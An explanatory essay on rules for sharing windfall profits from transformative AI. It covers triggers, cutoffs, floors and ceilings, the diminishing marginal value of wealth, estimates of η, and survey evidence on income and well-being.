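# Targets and cutoffs for sharing windfall gains from transformative AI

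## What a windfall is, and where a sharing rule can stop

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, most likely by taking over most of the work people are now paid to do. Nobody knows how large the resulting gains would be or who would collect them. Since 2014, a few philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules that would oblige whoever collects the gains to share them, and that are meant to be adopted before the gains arrive. Every such rule has a starting point, but it is much less settled whether it also needs a stopping point. A duty to share could last as long as the gains do, or it could end once everyone has enough to live on. A rule could also set a fixed amount that the developer and its investors may keep.

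A windfall here means gains from AI far above the cost of the work that produced them. That cost includes salaries, chips, electricity and the return that investors demanded for risking their money. Without that return, the definition would count ordinary compensation for risk as a windfall. In a 2019 talk, Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a slightly different test, defining a windfall as whatever a developer earns beyond what it could have expected without a fundamental breakthrough. O'Keefe put this at roughly trillions of dollars of profit a year, or more than 1% of the world's output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, uses yearly profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a guide. Gross world product is the value of everything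 the world economy produces in a year, and profit here means income before income tax.

These definitions differ slightly in what they count as a windfall. A firm that spent little and earned half a percent of gross world product would have a windfall under the first definition but fall short of the 1% line. A firm that spent trillions on its breakthrough might cross the line even though much of its profit only repaid its funders. Crossing the 1% line is best read as a sign that a firm probably has a windfall, not as a measure of the windfall's size.

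In economics, surplus is a broader concept, the gap between what a thing is worth to its buyer and what it costs to make. If a business would pay up to 100 for an AI service that costs 10 to supply, the sale creates a surplus of 90. At a price of 20, the buyer keeps 80 and the seller 10; at a price of 90, the split reverses. High prices also drive some buyers away, and the surplus those sales would have created is lost.

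### Why a few firms might collect much of it

O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons to expect concentration. First, automation shifts a company's income from wages to owners, and a small part of the population already owns most capital. Second, as in other digital industries, serving one more customer costs little, which gives the biggest supplier an advantage and pushes the market towards one or a few firms. The third reason is specific to machine learning. A system that can apply what it learned in one field to another makes each dataset more valuable to a firm that already works in several fields, which favours large companies over specialists.

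They also list what could weaken the trend. Capabilities might prove hard to transfer between fields, which would produce separate monopolies in many industries rather than a global one. Large data holdings would matter less if algorithms came to need less data or privacy law restricted its use. The transfer problem now seems less likely, since the leading firms sell one general model for coding, writing and analysis. The 2026 evidence on market share points towards concentration. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic took 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share, giving the two companies more than 80% together. But a large share of sales does not yet mean a large profit, because both firms are still spending heavily and price competition between even two or three suppliers can shift much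 of the surplus to their customers.

### Developers, states and the public

Developers and their investors gain through profit, which reaches them as dividends, higher share prices or pay in shares. O'Keefe suggested that, in an economy where money mattered less, a firm might reward its shareholders with vouchers for its own services, and a firm its shareholders no longer controlled might be run mainly to benefit insiders. A rule based only on reported profit would miss both kinds of gain.

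States gain through tax, or through ownership if they hold shares. Since the 1% guide counts profit before tax, a firm's windfall and the state's tax base are partly the same money, and a sharing rule has to specify who is paid first. States also start from very unequal positions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening economic divides, which Fortune reported under the headline *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

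The public could gain through wages, transfers and lower prices, but none of these is certain. Wages depend on how easily employers can replace people with machines. Automation raises pay where production still needs workers, because each worker becomes more valuable, but it lowers labour's share of income where machines can do the job alone. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the extreme case in which most people could find no paid work. Transfers require a state or a firm that is willing to pay them. Lower prices require competition, which keeps windfall profits from forming. The more of the surplus that reaches the public through lower prices, the less profit is left for a sharing rule to distribute.

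The public's position is worse in countries with no AI firm to tax. Governments spend tax revenue mainly on their own citizens, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, so a national tax on an AI firm does little for people elsewhere. Poor countries may also lose the usual route out of poverty, industrialising on cheap labour, because automation reduces that advantage. If workers in rich countries lose their jobs to automation first, they will also buy fewer imports. People in a country with no AI firm to tax may therefore gain little beyond lower prices.

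### Trigger, target, cutoff, floor and ceiling

The trigger of a sharing rule is the level of profit or value at which the duty to share begins, and the cutoff is the point at which that duty ends. The target is the condition the rule is meant to achieve, such as a decent income for everyone. A floor is a minimum guaranteed to every recipient, and a ceiling is the maximum that a person, investor or firm may keep.

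These are easy to confuse because quite different devices can lead to the same payments in a given year. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100 units from an AI system in a country that can tax the firm. The country's population is ten households with no other income, and each needs 4 units a year to live decently. The table shows what four rules would do if the firm's profit were 50, 100 or 1,000 units.

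| Rule | Profit of 50 | Profit of 100 | Profit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no cutoff: the firm gives households half of every unit above 20 | firm 35, households 15 | firm 60, households 40 | firm 510, households 490 |
| Trigger and cutoff: the same, but payments end once each household has 4 | firm 35, households 15 | firm 60, households 40 | firm 960, households 40 |
| Floor, no ceiling: the state taxes the firm just enough to give each household 4 | firm 10, households 40 | firm 60, households 40 | firm 960, households 40 |
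| Ceiling, no floor: the firm may keep 60 and the state takes the rest | firm 50, state 0 | firm 60, state 40 | firm 60, state 940 |

At a profit of 100, the firm keeps 60 whichever rule applies. But at a profit of 1,000, a rule with a trigger and no cutoff gives each household 49 units, about twelve times what it needs, and the firm must still share any further profit. Adding the cutoff lets the firm keep 450 units that would otherwise go to the households. The argument over stopping points is about whether those units do enough good in the households' hands to justify taking them, and whether the firm has a better claim to them.

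A floor works just like a cutoff in good years but very differently in bad ones, because a cutoff protects the payer from owing too much and a floor protects the recipient from getting too little. At a profit of 50, the firm owes 15 under the cutoff rule, which leaves the households far short, and 40 under the floor. The ceiling sets how much the firm may keep but guarantees the households nothing, because the state decides what to do with the other 940 units.

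The target in this example is 4 units for each household. The rule with a trigger and no cutoff reaches that target at a profit of 100 and continues past it, so a rule can have a target without a cutoff. A target can also serve as the cutoff, as in the philosopher John Rawls's duty of assistance, which ends once a struggling society can run its own decent institutions. A cutoff could also be independent of any target, such as a date or a total sum paid.

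Taxes usually have a trigger but no cutoff. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal for letting investors around the world buy into AI companies, suggests an extra 10% tax on the part of any income or capital gain above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. This tax has no upper limit beyond which it stops applying. At a rate of 100%, it would become a ceiling on how much of the income or gain the recipient could keep.

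### The trillion-dollar line in *Superintelligence*

In discussions of AI, the question goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Near the end, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He meant it as a moral norm that people could adopt at once, with laws and treaties to follow. As the online reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises his argument, it helps to start cooperating before anyone knows who stands to benefit most, though it is hard to interest people so early.

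Bostrom thought the principle allowed commerce. A firm could satisfy it by promising that profits up to some very high level, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders and other legal claimants as usual, and that everything above that would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. A state could similarly promise that if its GDP ever passed, say, 90% of the world's, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone.

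Bostrom called the trillion dollars a ceiling. It is also a trigger, because the firm's duty to share begins there. The two coincide only because the firm must give up all of the excess. If it had to give up half, the duty would still begin at a trillion dollars, but there would be no limit on what the firm could keep. The rule has no cutoff, so the excess would never go back to the shareholders, however rich humanity became, and it would be divided equally whether or not anyone was in need.

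Bostrom argued that the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because any particular firm was unlikely to earn a trillion dollars in a year and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. That was hard to dispute in 2014. How well it holds now depends on how close the leading firms are to earning that much.

### Orders of magnitude in late 2026

In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected world output for the year at $126.3 trillion, at market exchange rates. The fund's October forecast, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is just over $128 trillion, including $32.6 trillion for the United States and $21.6 trillion for China. One percent of gross world product is therefore about $1.28 trillion. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the total, far below Bostrom's 90%.

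Unless someone adjusts it, a threshold fixed in dollars takes effect at a slightly smaller share of world output each year as the economy grows. By IMF figures, a trillion dollars was about 1.4% of average annual world output between 2008 and 2017. It is about 0.8% now, and the IMF's projection puts it at about 0.6% in 2031. A threshold set as a percentage of world output rises with growth.

No company earns close to $1.28 trillion a year. Apple, the most valuable company, had a market value of $5.1 trillion in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Large technology companies often trade at around twenty to forty times yearly earnings, so a company of Apple's value might earn about $130 billion to $255 billion a year. This is only a rough inference from share prices, but it suggests that the 1% line is about five to ten times the profits of the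 largest companies.

The AI developers are much further off in profit, though not in value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). It ended its first day on the stock market, 19 November, at about $1.75 trillion. Two weeks later, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put its value near $2.2 trillion, almost six times the February figure. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March, and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) gives a reported $1.25 trillion for November.

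Those values reflect what investors expect from all future years together, so they can't be compared directly with a trigger that counts one year's profit. EconoTimes reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, and that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, though the two companies keep their accounts differently. Four quarters like that would bring Anthropic $68 billion. Even if all of that were profit, it would have to grow about nineteenfold to reach 1% of gross world product.

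Bostrom's claim that the promise is nearly free has become weaker. At twenty times earnings, a firm sure of making a trillion dollars a year would be worth $20 trillion. If Anthropic's whole value came from the chance of reaching that level soon, its December share price would imply odds of about one in nine. The real odds are surely lower, because much of the value must come from more ordinary profits. The promise would also take only the excess over a trillion. Still, a promise that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $22 billion, which is too much for managers to ignore.

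ABC News calculated that a trillion dollars divided among the world's 8.2 billion people comes to almost $122 each. That is about forty days' income for someone living on three dollars a day. Under Bostrom's rule, a firm would have to earn $2 trillion in a year to pay everyone that much, and about $9.2 trillion, some 7% of gross world product, to pay everyone $1,000.

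## How the value of extra wealth falls, and when that implies a cutoff

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) uses a figure of about $40,000 a year for the average American's consumption. At that rate, $122 covers little more than a day, while for a very poor person it would be forty days' income. Much of the case for sharing a windfall rests on that difference. But each extra dollar can do less good than the one before and still do some good, so the decline doesn't by itself show that further payments must eventually become pointless, as a common argument for stopping assumes.

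### The standard utility function

Economists call the value a person gets from consumption utility, and they most often write it as

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = log c when η = 1.

Here c is consumption and η (eta) is a number that someone has to estimate or choose. The marginal value of consumption, the good that one more unit does, is the slope of this function, c^(−η). Raising consumption by 1% lowers the marginal value by about η%. If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much at η = 1, about a third as much at η = 1.5 and a quarter as much at η = 2. At η = 0, a dollar would do the same good for everyone. The same number appears as γ, θ, μ or ε in other papers.

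People who say wealth "saturates" may mean that its marginal value falls, which is true in this function for every η above zero. Others may mean that total value has an upper limit, which is true only if η is above 1. Or they may mean saturation in the strict sense, that marginal value reaches zero, which never happens here because c^(−η) is positive for every c. Showing strict saturation would require a different function that goes flat at some income, and evidence that real people have reached that income.

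When η is above 1, the formula gives negative values that rise towards zero as consumption grows. The negative sign doesn't affect comparisons between levels of consumption, because only the differences between values matter. Since the values never exceed zero, someone who consumes c can gain at most c^(1−η)/(η−1), however wealthy they become. If their consumption rises k-fold, they get a share 1 − k^(1−η) of that possible gain, and k^(1−η) remains.

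| Consumption multiplied by | η = 1.25 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |

At η = 1.5, a tenfold rise captures 68% of the remaining gain in utility from any starting level. The share is the same for a person on three dollars a day as for a millionaire, though the poorer person has far more left to gain. Log utility has no upper limit, so the share of the remaining gain is undefined. Going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds exactly as much utility as going from $1 billion to $10 billion.

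An upper limit on utility does not by itself justify a cutoff. At η = 2, someone whose consumption has grown a hundredfold has only 1% of the original possible gain left, which it seems fair to call negligible. But whoever writes a sharing rule is choosing between people, and if one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra unit of consumption still does four times as much good for the poorer one, however rich both are.

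### Where sharing stops

Suppose the aim is to maximize the sum of everyone's utility, the total to divide is fixed, and moving money costs nothing. If η is above zero, an extra unit is worth more to a poorer person than to a richer one, so moving money from richer to poorer raises the sum until everyone has the same amount. No particular income, such as the cost of a decent life, has a special role.

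If one person owns the firm with a profit of 1,000 units, and ten households need 4 each, a rule that ends payments at 4 leaves the owner with 960, or 240 times as much as each household. The next unit would do 240 times as much good for a household as for the owner at η = 1, and 57,600 times as much at η = 2. If transfers cost nothing, falling marginal value would favor continuing them until the owner and each household had about 91. Ending payments at 4 therefore needs a different justification, such as the owner's right to the money or a special duty to meet basic needs.

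Real transfers have costs because taxes discourage some work and investment, administrators need salaries, and some of the money never reaches the recipients. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much leakage people would accept.

The utility function gives an answer. Let λ be the share that leaks out. Taking one unit from the rich person costs c_rich^(−η), and the 1 − λ units that arrive are worth (1 − λ) × c_poor^(−η). The transfer does more good than harm as long as the second amount is larger, and the two are equal when

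c_rich / c_poor = (1/(1−λ))^(1/η).

If half the money is lost in the transfer, sharing stops when the rich person has twice as much as the poor one at η = 1, or about 1.41 times as much at η = 2. If nine tenths is lost, sharing stops at 10 times as much at η = 1 and about 3.2 times as much at η = 2.

In *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the UK Treasury, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom run the calculation the other way, starting with one person who consumes twice as much as another. A small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one is worthwhile even if up to 50% of it is lost when η is 1, 58% when it is 1.25, 65% when it is 1.5 and 75% when it is 2. The average American consumes about 36 times as much as someone living on three dollars a day, so the tolerable loss on a transfer between them is 97% when η is 1 and more than 99% when it is 1.5.

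Here the falling value of money, combined with a cost, does imply a cutoff, but the cutoff is a ratio rather than a fixed amount. If the owner's profit grows tenfold and the leak stays the same, the level at which payments to the households stop also grows tenfold. Reducing the leak from 50% to 10% lowers the stopping ratio at η = 1 from 2 to 1.11.

A leak can leave the amount the rich should give unchanged, or even raise it. With half the money lost and η at 1, the owner of the firm ends up with 91 units and each household with about 45. The owner would also keep 91 with no leak. At η = 2, the owner keeps 91 units if nothing is lost, 66 if half is lost and 31 if nine tenths is lost, because the households stay poor for longer and each unit that reaches them is worth more to them. These figures assume that sharing does not affect the size of the profit. If heavier sharing reduced the profit,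 the leak would grow with each unit taken and sharing would stop sooner.

How much of an AI windfall would be lost in sharing it depends on what the rule takes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return to capital, which investors require before they will invest, from rents, the returns above that. Taxing normal returns discourages investment, while taxing rents causes no efficiency loss. A windfall as defined here is very nearly a rent, so its λ should be small, limited mostly to administration, avoidance and waste. Sharing would then continue almost to the point of equality.

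It is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put 100 into each of ten AI developers and only one succeeds. The winner has to earn 1,000 for the investors to get their money back, although its own costs were 100. The other 900 looks like a windfall to an outsider, but investors who expected a rule to take it would not have invested. Korinek and Lockwood note that high returns under uncertainty may be compensation for risk. A tax that avoided the problem would have to offset losses as fully as it taxed gains, which is hard in practice. If the harm comes mainly from taking profit that investors were counting on, the remedy is a high trigger for sharing. That harm is no reason to stop sharing at even higher levels of profit, where the least value is lost.

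### Estimates of η

Economists infer η from several kinds of behaviour. One method assumes that lawmakers set income tax rates so that everyone gives up the same utility. If a person pays 25% of their income in tax overall and 35% on the last pound earned, then η is log 0.65 divided by log 0.75, or about 1.5. Groom and David Maddison used this method and got 1.52 from the UK tax schedule, and about 1.57 from the schedules of 1949 to 2010.

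They also estimated η from saving. The more people dislike uneven consumption, the less they delay spending when interest rates rise, and the size of this response in UK data implies an η of about 1.6. Spending on insurance gave the highest value, 2.19. An older estimate from British surveys of life satisfaction is 1.32, with a margin of error that includes 1; the next section examines this kind of evidence. Groom and Maddison's pooled figure is 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61.

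That interval understates the real uncertainty. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* notes that tax schedules reflect revenue needs, work incentives and political bargaining as well as ideas of fair sacrifice, and that people's reasons for buying insurance tell us little about how a society should weigh one person's gain against another's. In a survey of economists, the mean estimate was 1.35 and the median was 1. Some estimates based on foreign aid are below 1, but these may reflect how little governments care about foreigners rather than how slowly they think the value of money falls.

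The estimates are much too weak to establish that total value has an upper limit, although most are above 1, which implies a limit if taken literally. They all come from ordinary incomes, but the limit depends on what happens as wealth grows without end. A function that fits British taxpayers at η = 1.5 could take another shape at a hundred times their income. The stopping ratio is far less sensitive to η. If half the money is lost, the ratio is 2 at η = 1 and 1.59 at η = 1.5, so people who disagree about the upper limit can still agree fairly closely on how far to share.

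### How governments use the number

The British government builds η into the discount rate it uses to compare present and future benefits, because an extra pound will do people less good if they are richer later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses an η of 1 and an expected growth rate of 2% a year in consumption per person, which together contribute 1 × 2% = 2 percentage points. Another 1.5 points for impatience and the risk of catastrophe bring the rate to 3.5%. With an η of 1.5, the rate would be 4.5%.

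The same arithmetic applies to when a windfall should be shared. If AI made recipients' own consumption grow by 10% a year, a payment thirty years from now would do about one seventeenth as much good as the same payment today, even at η = 1. If their consumption did not grow, waiting would not cause this loss.

British officials compare people living at the same time in a separate step. In the basic calculation, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) lets them enter a transfer as a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so the two cancel. This amounts to setting η at 0, and it would make any sharing of a windfall look worthless. Officials must then show who gains and who loses. They can do this with welfare weights, calculated as (a group's income ÷ the national median) raised to the power −η. The Treasury sets η at 1.3 for these weights, so a pound for a household on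 half the median income counts as about £2.46, and a pound for one on ten times the median counts as about 5p. The weight shrinks as income rises but never reaches zero.

The British government has been using two values, 1 across time and 1.3 across people. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend 1.25 for both, from a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. They defend the common value mainly as a simplification, since how much a society minds inequality between generations is a separate question from how much it minds inequality between people living at the same time.

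American practice has changed more sharply. In November 2023, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget let federal agencies use income weights of the same form. The office withdrew the part on regulation in February 2025 and returned to its 2003 version, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes. A sharing rule that took its η from official guidance would have changed twice in under a year and a half.

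### Can new goods keep the value of money up?

All of this treats consumption as a single quantity, which the economist Philip Trammell thinks is a mistake in comparisons over long periods. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If one curve u(c) covered both societies, the American's consumption would have to be more than infinite.

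The usual fix is to correct the inflation figures. Statisticians work out how much extra income would make up for the absence of a new product, then count the product as that much extra consumption. Trammell replies that for some products, no amount of extra income would be enough. For example, no number of horses makes up for the absence of modern medicine. He sets aside the pleasure of owning more horses than one's neighbours, because it depends on rank and would vanish if everyone's herd grew together.

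Trammell replaces the single curve with a separate one for each of N products. A person who spends c evenly across them consumes c/N of each and gets N times the utility of c/N. Total utility then has an upper limit of N/(η−1), which rises as new products arrive. The marginal value of money is (c/N)^(−η), so it depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the number of products both double, marginal value stays the same and total utility doubles.

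The argument works only for products that older ones can't replace. It doesn't apply to a double-sized loaf of bread, which provides nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. Standard growth models treat new products as substitutes for old ones, and in those models enough of the old goods can bring people to any level of well-being. Trammell grants that older products can replace many new ones, but his argument requires only that they can't replace all of them. Medicine alone probably makes that a safe assumption.

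It is harder to tell whether such products have arrived fast enough to matter, and Trammell's evidence is indirect. People act as if η were high when they avoid risk, but as if it were low when they save for a richer future. A growing range of products would explain the gap, because savers would expect to have better things to buy. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, people discount the future by 1% a year and consumption grows by 2% a year. An economist who ignores new products would infer an η of 3/2, or 1.5. But if the range of products is growing by 1% a year, consumption per product is growing by only 1%, and the true η is 3.

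The British estimates, 2.19 from insurance and about 1.6 from saving, differ in the direction Trammell predicts. However, Groom and Maddison could not rule out that a single value underlies all their results, and Trammell points out that habits, or a wish to keep up with others, would produce the same pattern. His 2023 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), concludes that standard models understate how much growth adds to welfare.

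New products do not change how a sharing rule compares rich and poor people alive at the same time. Both choose from the same products, so N cancels from the comparison. A person with twice another's consumption still gets 2^(−η) as much good from the next unit, and the leaky-bucket ratio stays the same. Trammell agrees that redistribution within a period remains very valuable in his model. New products do undermine a cutoff fixed in money, because an income that buys nearly everything worth having today may fall well short once there is more to buy. They also give some reason to invest part of a windfall and pay it out later, which has to be weighed against the case for paying early while recipients are poor.

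The cancellation fails if the rich can buy things that the poor can't get at all. In Trammell's formula, someone with ten times the consumption and ten times the range of products would value the next unit as much as the poorer person does. AI might create such goods, for example very expensive anti-ageing treatments. Even then, the rich shouldn't necessarily keep the money, because spending it on making the treatments cheaper could do more good than leaving it with them or giving it to the poor.

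### When the upper limit decides the answer

The upper limit on utility matters far more in a gamble that risks everything. Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To compare consumption with survival, he sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility function so that being alive is better. With η above 1, that constant is the most utility anyone can have in a year.

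The society should continue until the danger to life outweighs the growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money does less for them and an extra year of life is better. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should continue until the multiple reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends almost entirely on η. Under log utility, the multiple rises so slowly that the society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2, the society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says the 1% annual risk is only an illustration, and the log result is sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, the growth rate is only five times the risk, which is below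 the present multiple of six, so the society should not start at all, whichever η it uses.

In a second version, the risk comes all at once and the reward is infinite consumption. If η is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing. If η is 2, the highest acceptable risk is about 7%, hardly more than the 5% acceptable for growth of 10% a year. Infinite wealth adds so little because people are already fairly close to the upper limit on utility.

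Raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable chance of extinction in Jones's first model from one in three to one in twenty-five, but lowers the stopping ratio for a half-empty bucket only from 2 to 1.41. The acceptable chance of extinction depends on how much total value remains to be gained, while the stopping ratio depends on how two people's marginal values compare. Using the same η for both is also open to some doubt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which tests values from 0.7 to 2 in a similar model, cautions that a person's willingness to shift consumption between years need not match humanity's willingness to risk its own survival.

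In Jones's model, poor people have more reason to accept the gamble than people who are already comfortable, because they have more to gain from growth. Sharing early gains widely would therefore weaken the case for taking large risks to get later ones.

If successful AI also halves the death rate, the risk he finds acceptable at η = 2 rises from about 5% to 29%, because extra years don't lose value in the way extra consumption does. For the same reason, the British Treasury discounts health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. It assumes that a year of life is worth no less to people who have grown richer. So even if the value of consumption has an upper limit, a windfall that pays for longer lives could keep doing good after people have little left to gain from buying more.

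## What studies of income and well-being show

The estimates of η from taxes, saving and insurance infer the value of money from what people and governments do. Survey researchers instead ask people about their well-being and compare the answers across incomes. The popular belief that money stops mattering at about $75,000 a year comes from this work. If this were true, there would be saturation in the strict sense at that income, and a sharing rule would have an obvious cutoff.

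The surveys measure two kinds of well-being. Emotional well-being is how people feel from day to day. Life evaluation is how they judge their lives as a whole when they stop to think about them. Surveys usually measure life evaluation with the Cantril ladder, which runs from 0 for the worst possible life for the respondent to 10 for the best.

Researchers usually compare these scores with the logarithm of income. If the result is a straight line,

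score = a + b × log(income),

then every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69 × b. Each doubling takes twice as much money as the one before, so the gain per dollar halves each time. This is log utility (η = 1), provided the scores measure well-being evenly. Saturation would show up as a flat line.

### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt enjoyment or worry for much of it. Richer groups reported better emotional well-being up to a point, but people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 reported no worse than people above $120,000. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that the plateau began somewhere in the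 next band down, $60,000 to $90,000, whose midpoint is the widely cited figure of $75,000.

The study behind the popular belief that happiness stops rising above a certain income found a plateau only in daily emotions, not in life evaluation. The top income group was 0.23 of a step higher on the life-evaluation ladder than the second, which was 0.23 higher than the third.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau at that income. Killingsworth collected 1.7 million answers from 33,391 working Americans, who were prompted on their phones at random moments to mark how they felt on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Well-being rose linearly with log income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. He suspected that the yes-or-no questions in earlier studies had hidden the rise. In the studies that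 found a plateau, well over 80% of high earners' answers were the most positive ones available, compared with 5.5% of all answers in his data. His participants were not a random sample, though their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

The two sides then analyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) ranked people by happiness within each income group, then compared people of the same rank across income groups. At the 15th percentile, among the unhappiest people, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then stopped rising. At the median it kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

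This explains both earlier results. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the Gallup questions to a dementia test that most healthy people pass. Such a test can measure how ill patients are, but it can't identify which healthy people are sharpest. The Gallup questions measured unhappiness, which stops falling at high incomes, perhaps because the rest comes from heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression.

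The reanalysis leaves little support for a plateau among people in general. It also shows that income and daily feelings are only weakly linked at any income level. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* reviews some analyses of American and German data that find no link between income and daily happiness.

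### Satiation points around the world

The best evidence for a plateau in life evaluation is *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2018). The study fitted flexible curves to Gallup's surveys of 1.7 million people in 164 countries to find the income at which scores stopped rising. Worldwide, life evaluation stopped rising at $95,000. Gallup gives the corresponding figures as $60,000 for positive emotions and $75,000 for negative ones. The incomes are adjusted for local prices and household size, so $95,000 for a person living alone corresponds to $190,000 for a household of four.

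| Region | Median income | Life evaluation stops rising at | Respondents above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3,294 | $40,000 | 686 (0.3%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $7,507 | $35,000 | 1,486 (1.1%) |
| Eastern Europe and the Balkans | $14,513 | $45,000 | 1,754 (1.0%) |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $37,535 | $100,000 | 4,465 (2.5%) |
| Australia and New Zealand | $43,755 | $125,000 | 267 (1.9%) |
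| Northern America | $48,524 | $105,000 | 1,828 (10.0%) |

The last column is a reason for caution. In most regions, only one or two respondents in a hundred had incomes above the supposed plateau, so the curve may look flat there only because there are too few people to show a slope. Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because worldwide the 12,800 people above $95,000 averaged 7.40 on the ladder, against 7.58 at the plateau, and Western Europe and Northern America showed similar drops. The results also depend on how flexible the curve is. For negative emotions in Western Europe, a curve with six joints put the plateau at $95,000, and one with four joints put it at $50,000. Jebb and colleagues preferred the four-joint curve because the six-joint one seemed to fit noise. They may well be right, but a threshold that depends this much on the choice of curve is a poor basis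 for a legal cutoff.

Even if the plateaus are real, they do not suggest a universal level of "enough", because they tend to come at higher incomes in richer regions. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, from the French statistics institute, finds a similar spread among rich countries. Life satisfaction levels off at €30,000 in France, €45,000 in Britain and, only partially, €80,000 in the United States. If money stopped helping once it had met basic needs, the plateau should come at about the same income everywhere after adjusting for prices. People may instead be comparing themselves with their neighbours, or there may be more worth buying in a richer place. Either way, the threshold would probably rise as AI made a country richer.

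*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), a newer analysis of the same worldwide poll, shows no such flattening in 1.5 million responses from 2009 to 2019. For the poorer three quarters of respondents, with incomes up to about $11,500 a year, a straight line fitted ladder scores against log income well. Most of the richer respondents placed themselves higher on the ladder than the line predicted. Only 1% had more than $75,000, however, so this is also weak evidence about the highest incomes.

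### What $10,000 adds at two incomes

Oparina and colleagues find that one additional unit of log income is associated with an additional 0.4 of a step on the ladder, after allowing for country, age, health, education and employment. Suppose two people have incomes of $10,000 and $100,000, and each receives an extra $10,000 a year. The first person's income doubles, which corresponds to a gain of 0.4 × log 2, or 0.28 of a step. The second person's income rises by a tenth, which corresponds to 0.4 × log 1.1, or 0.04 of a step. The poorer person's gain is about seven times as large, and the richer person would need an extra $100,000 a year to match it.

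The figure of 0.4 may be too high. When Oparina and colleagues tracked the same people over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, the slope was only a quarter to a half of what they found by comparing different people in those surveys. If a quarter is right, the two gains shrink to 0.07 and 0.01, but the first is still seven times the second. The case for paying the poorer person therefore depends little on how strongly money affects well-being overall.

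The case for paying the poorer person also holds whether or not life evaluation plateaus. If it stops rising at $95,000, the payment to the richer person does nothing to raise it, and the case for paying the poorer person is even stronger. A plateau would matter when deciding whether to keep paying people once everyone has reached $95,000.

### Lotteries and cash grants

All these comparisons could be misleading, because happier people may earn more, and traits such as confidence may raise both income and happiness. In Killingsworth's data, a sense of control over one's life accounted for 74% of the link between income and feelings. Higher income may give people that sense of control, but feeling in control may also help them earn more.

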